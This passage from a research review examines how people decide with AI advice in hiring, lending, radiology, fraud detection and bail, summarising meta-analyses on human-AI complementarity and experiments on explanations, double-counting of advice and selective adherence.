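The main result was that, in both hiring and lending, people chose applicants no better with AI than without it, and would have done better by following its recommendations. The applicants recommended by the generic model solved 8% more sums than the ones people chose in the hiring task, and repaid 9% more in the lending task.

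Other results differed. The bankers thought the software was less fair and less accurate than the HR professionals did, and said they relied on it less. When they chose without AI, they showed no clear preference by gender, nationality or age, and gave more weight to income. The preference for women over men in the combined results evidently came from the HR professionals. A finding about which group people favour may therefore not hold in another profession, even when the applicants and the screen stay the same.

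The similar main results are limited evidence that findings carry over between hiring and lending, because the two tasks are almost the same on all four dimensions. In both, the stakes were a few euros, professional training was of little use, and the software predicted an outcome that nobody could see. The bankers had to guess how generous a stranger would be, without the credit history a real loan officer would have. The comparison suggests that calling a task "hiring" or "lending" matters little if the task itself hardly changes, but it can't show that recruiters and loan officers use software in the same way at work.

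### Pairs against the better partner

Dell'Acqua's recruiters did slightly better with a realistic tool than without one, but no better than the tool alone. To find out how common this is, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The researchers put the results on a common scale called Hedges' g:

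g = (average score of people with AI − average score of the comparison) ÷ standard deviation

The measure also includes a small correction for small samples, and a g of 0.5 is usually considered a medium-sized effect.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new version of the first analysis, covering generative AI, in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026). AI agents find the papers, read them and extract the numbers. The new version covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

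| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| People with AI, compared with people alone | +0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | +0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

People usually perform better with AI than without it, but a person and an AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone. Complementarity, where the pair outperforms both, is therefore the exception, and it has not become more common with generative AI. The 2026 analysis has only 171 results comparing the pair with the better of the two, because few researchers measured how well the AI performed alone.

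The 2024 analysis also shows when pairs succeed. If people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). If the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI (−0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same screen, the same source of participants and an AI that was right 73% of the time:

| | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
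| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People who are good at a task can probably also tell when the AI has made a mistake, while people who are bad at it can't, which leads them to reject good advice and accept bad advice. Dell'Acqua's recruiters fit this pattern, since they were less accurate alone than either of the realistic tools.

The averages slightly understate how well pairs do compared with their better member, because researchers identify that member after seeing the scores, and a high score is sometimes partly luck. The results also vary widely, and nearly all of the variation in the 2024 analysis reflected real differences between experiments, so the average is a poor predictor of how any particular tool will perform.

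The newer analysis is also not a direct update on hiring, because it leaves out simulated AI and simple predictive models. Those exclusions rule out the résumé experiment, Dell'Acqua's tools and the Commission's random forests.

### Why the radiologists gained nothing

For *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues hired 227 professional radiologists to assess past chest X-rays. The experiment had four conditions, in which radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with the AI's predicted probabilities, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), which reuses the data, describes the part of the experiment in which no radiologist saw the same patient twice. In that part, 159 radiologists each read 60 cases, 15 in each condition.

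The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participating radiologists, measured against the answers of five experienced chest specialists. It was an image classifier from 2019, so its accuracy is now mostly of historical interest, but how the radiologists used it is still relevant.

On average, the AI's predictions did not improve the radiologists' assessments, although the radiologists moved their estimates towards them. The predictions improved assessments when the AI was confident and made them worse when it was unsure. They also helped radiologists who were uncertain, but made the assessments of confident radiologists worse. Clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve the radiologists' assessments.

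More information should never make an ideal decision-maker worse, so the radiologists must have combined the information badly. Agarwal and colleagues found that the radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and treated it as independent of that judgement, although both were based on the same image.

The second mistake can make a radiologist overestimate the chance that a patient has a condition. Suppose one patient in ten has the condition, so the odds are 1 to 9. A shadow on the image is three times as common in patients with the condition, so a radiologist who sees it should raise the odds to 3 to 9, or a 25% chance. If the AI bases its prediction only on the same shadow, its advice adds no information. But a radiologist who treats the advice as new evidence will triple the odds again, to 9 to 9, and report a 50% chance.

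Giving the AI too little weight would not cause this problem by itself, because a radiologist who made only that mistake would still gain something from the advice, though less than they could have.

Recruiters could easily double-count in the same way, by giving an applicant credit for a degree and then giving more credit because software ranked the applicant highly for the same degree. The AI interview at micro1 largely avoided this problem because, like the clinical history, it supplied new information.

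### Dividing the work instead of sharing it

Agarwal and colleagues calculate that, because of these mistakes, most cases should go either to a radiologist or to the AI, and few to a radiologist with AI advice. Pranav Rajpurkar, a co-author, later argued for this separation of roles in an editorial with the physician Eric Topol. In the press release from the Radiological Society of North America, RSNA (2025), he describes the profession as "stuck between distrust and dependence".

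*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online experiment that tested a division of labour between people and AI. Participants judged statements true or false, with a bonus for accuracy, and saw the AI's estimate of the probability that each was true. If a well-calibrated AI gives statements a 95% chance of being true, someone who always agrees will be right 95% of the time. When the AI was confident, participants were less accurate than they would have been by always agreeing with it, because they sometimes overruled it.

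The best policy let the AI decide the cases where it was confident and gave the rest to people. This did better than the AI alone, so people's decisions helped, but showing them the AI's estimates for their cases barely improved the results.

The researchers also found that people in this task overruled the AI almost entirely because they were overconfident in their own knowledge, not because they distrusted it, so an employer who responded by advertising the software's accuracy would be addressing the wrong problem.

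The experiment also tests Dell'Acqua's theory that better advice can lead to worse decisions because people stop making an effort. Participants made less effort when the AI was confident, but the benefit of better advice outweighed the loss. This result doesn't refute the theory, which allows for either outcome, but it makes the case for deliberately buying a weaker tool look poor, at least for tasks like this one.

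The experiment used GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026, the best policy would still leave some cases to people but would do barely better than the AI alone. The same could happen in other tasks with a clear right answer as models improve. This result is harder to apply to hiring, because employers rarely know the right answer and so can rarely check whether the software's confidence is justified.

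The EU's human oversight rules would also be an obstacle to a policy that removes people from the easiest cases. Under such a policy, nobody would be there to notice if the software made high-confidence errors about one group.

### Explanations for fraud analysts and lenders

In hiring experiments, explanations rarely helped people reject wrong advice. Fraud detection is a good place to check this, because the analysts are professionals and it usually becomes clear whether a payment was fraudulent. *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021) describes a system at an online retailer that scores each payment for risk. When the score is inconclusive, an analyst looks at details such as the shipping address and billing email, then accepts or declines the payment.

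That study tested whether explanations of the score helped. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the test under conditions closer to the analysts' real work. Unlike the earlier study, they found no evidence that the explanations added anything. A later article by Chen and Talwalkar names the three explanation methods as LIME, SHAP and Tree Interpreter, which are general-purpose techniques for estimating how much each piece of information contributed to a prediction. The Commission's hiring tool also used LIME.

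The two fraud studies used the same kind of analysts and the same task, but apparently minor changes to the design were enough to reverse the conclusion. When hiring experiments disagree about explanations, similarly small design differences may be the cause.

Chen and Talwalkar also describe an experiment on matching scientific papers with suitable reviewers, a task similar to matching applicants with jobs. Most participants who saw highlights from standard explanation methods thought they were useful, but they made worse decisions than participants who saw no highlights. Highlights that were not based on the model's reasoning did help. These marked passages in the paper that resembled passages in the reviewer's own work, so participants could check the match themselves. This result supports the idea of a hiring tool that points recruiters to the relevant line in a résumé, though the experiment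 used stand-ins for the real decision-makers.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) describes a lending pilot with 121 lay people. Participants decided on 12 loan applications from a real lending website, and the AI's recommendation was wrong on four of them. Some participants saw only the recommendation, some also saw how important each factor was to the model, and some saw the model's predicted profit or loss from each choice. People who saw the predicted profit or loss followed the AI more, especially when it was wrong.

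A dollar figure comes from the same model as the recommendation and will be wrong in the same cases, even though it looks like a fact about the loan. A hiring display such as "expected to stay 3.2 years" would carry the same risk. The pilot was small, and the answers it treated as correct were estimates, because nobody knows how a refused loan would have turned out.

The two meta-analyses seem to disagree about explanations. The 2024 one found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 one found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations. The 2026 result comes from comparing different experiments, which may have differed in many other ways. It also measures the gain over people working alone, which explanations could increase just by persuading people to follow an AI that performs better than they do. Explanations in fluent prose may also work better than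 older kinds, but the averages can't show whether they do.

### Following advice selectively

The hiring experiments produced little evidence of selective adherence, but research on public officials suggests more of it. Gaudeul and colleagues cite several studies in which people relied on AI more when it supported what they already believed. In one of them, Friso Selten and colleagues (2023) found that officials who deal directly with the public trusted AI recommendations if these confirmed their professional judgement.

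In this experiment, professionals' preferences did not influence their choices more with AI than without it. The Commission's conference paper concludes that they followed the generic model more often when its biases matched their preferences. But that would happen even if they never looked at the software, because someone who prefers men will often pick the applicant whom a model biased towards men recommends. Comparing the influence of preferences with and without AI is therefore a better test.

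The one hint of selectivity was that the generic model's preference for men influenced male professionals more than female ones. The full report is inconsistent about nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues write in one place that the model influenced Germans more, and in another that the change was greater among Italians.

In the Wisconsin trial, the judge seemed to respond to the risk scores differently for women and men, although the scores did not use gender. The share of women released on a signed promise was 79% without the scores and 84% with them, while the share of men was 74% without them and 72% with them. The judge seemed to become stricter mainly with men whom the scores rated as risky. This pattern could arise if the judge accepted reassuring scores about women and alarming scores about men, but with only 400 women in the data, it could also be due to chance. Imai and colleagues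 call the evidence only suggestive. They found no substantial effect on racial differences.

Selective adherence may be more common among officials than among recruiters, but the difference could also come from how the studies measured it. Officials reported how much they trusted a recommendation, while most of the hiring experiments recorded what people chose.

### Which hiring findings appear elsewhere

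In the table, "hiring only" means the studies from other fields did not test the finding.

| Finding from hiring | Status | Evidence from other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Advice can change decisions | Several domains | Radiologists and hotline screeners changed their judgements; bail decisions hardly moved |
| Pairs usually do worse than their better member | Several domains | Both meta-analyses |
| General-purpose explanations rarely help people reject wrong advice | Several domains | Fraud detection, lending and reviewer matching; the 2026 meta-analysis links explanations to larger gains over people alone |
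| New information helps more than a second look at the same information | Several domains | Clinical history helped radiologists, and AI predictions did not |
| Professionals may reject advice that is better than their own judgement | Several domains | The Commission's bankers and, early on, some radiologists, though nobody checked which rejected clots were real |
| Biased advice shifts shortlists between equally qualified candidates | Hiring only | No direct counterpart, because most other tasks take one case at a time |
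| The order of a list changes who gets chosen | Hiring only | Not tested |
| HR professionals favour women when they choose without AI | Contradicted elsewhere | Bankers who saw the same applicants showed no clear preference |
| A more accurate tool can lead to worse decisions | Contradicted elsewhere | In fact-checking, people made less effort but still gained from better advice |
| Professionals fail to catch wrong advice | Contradicted elsewhere | Hotline screeners followed mistaken scores less often |
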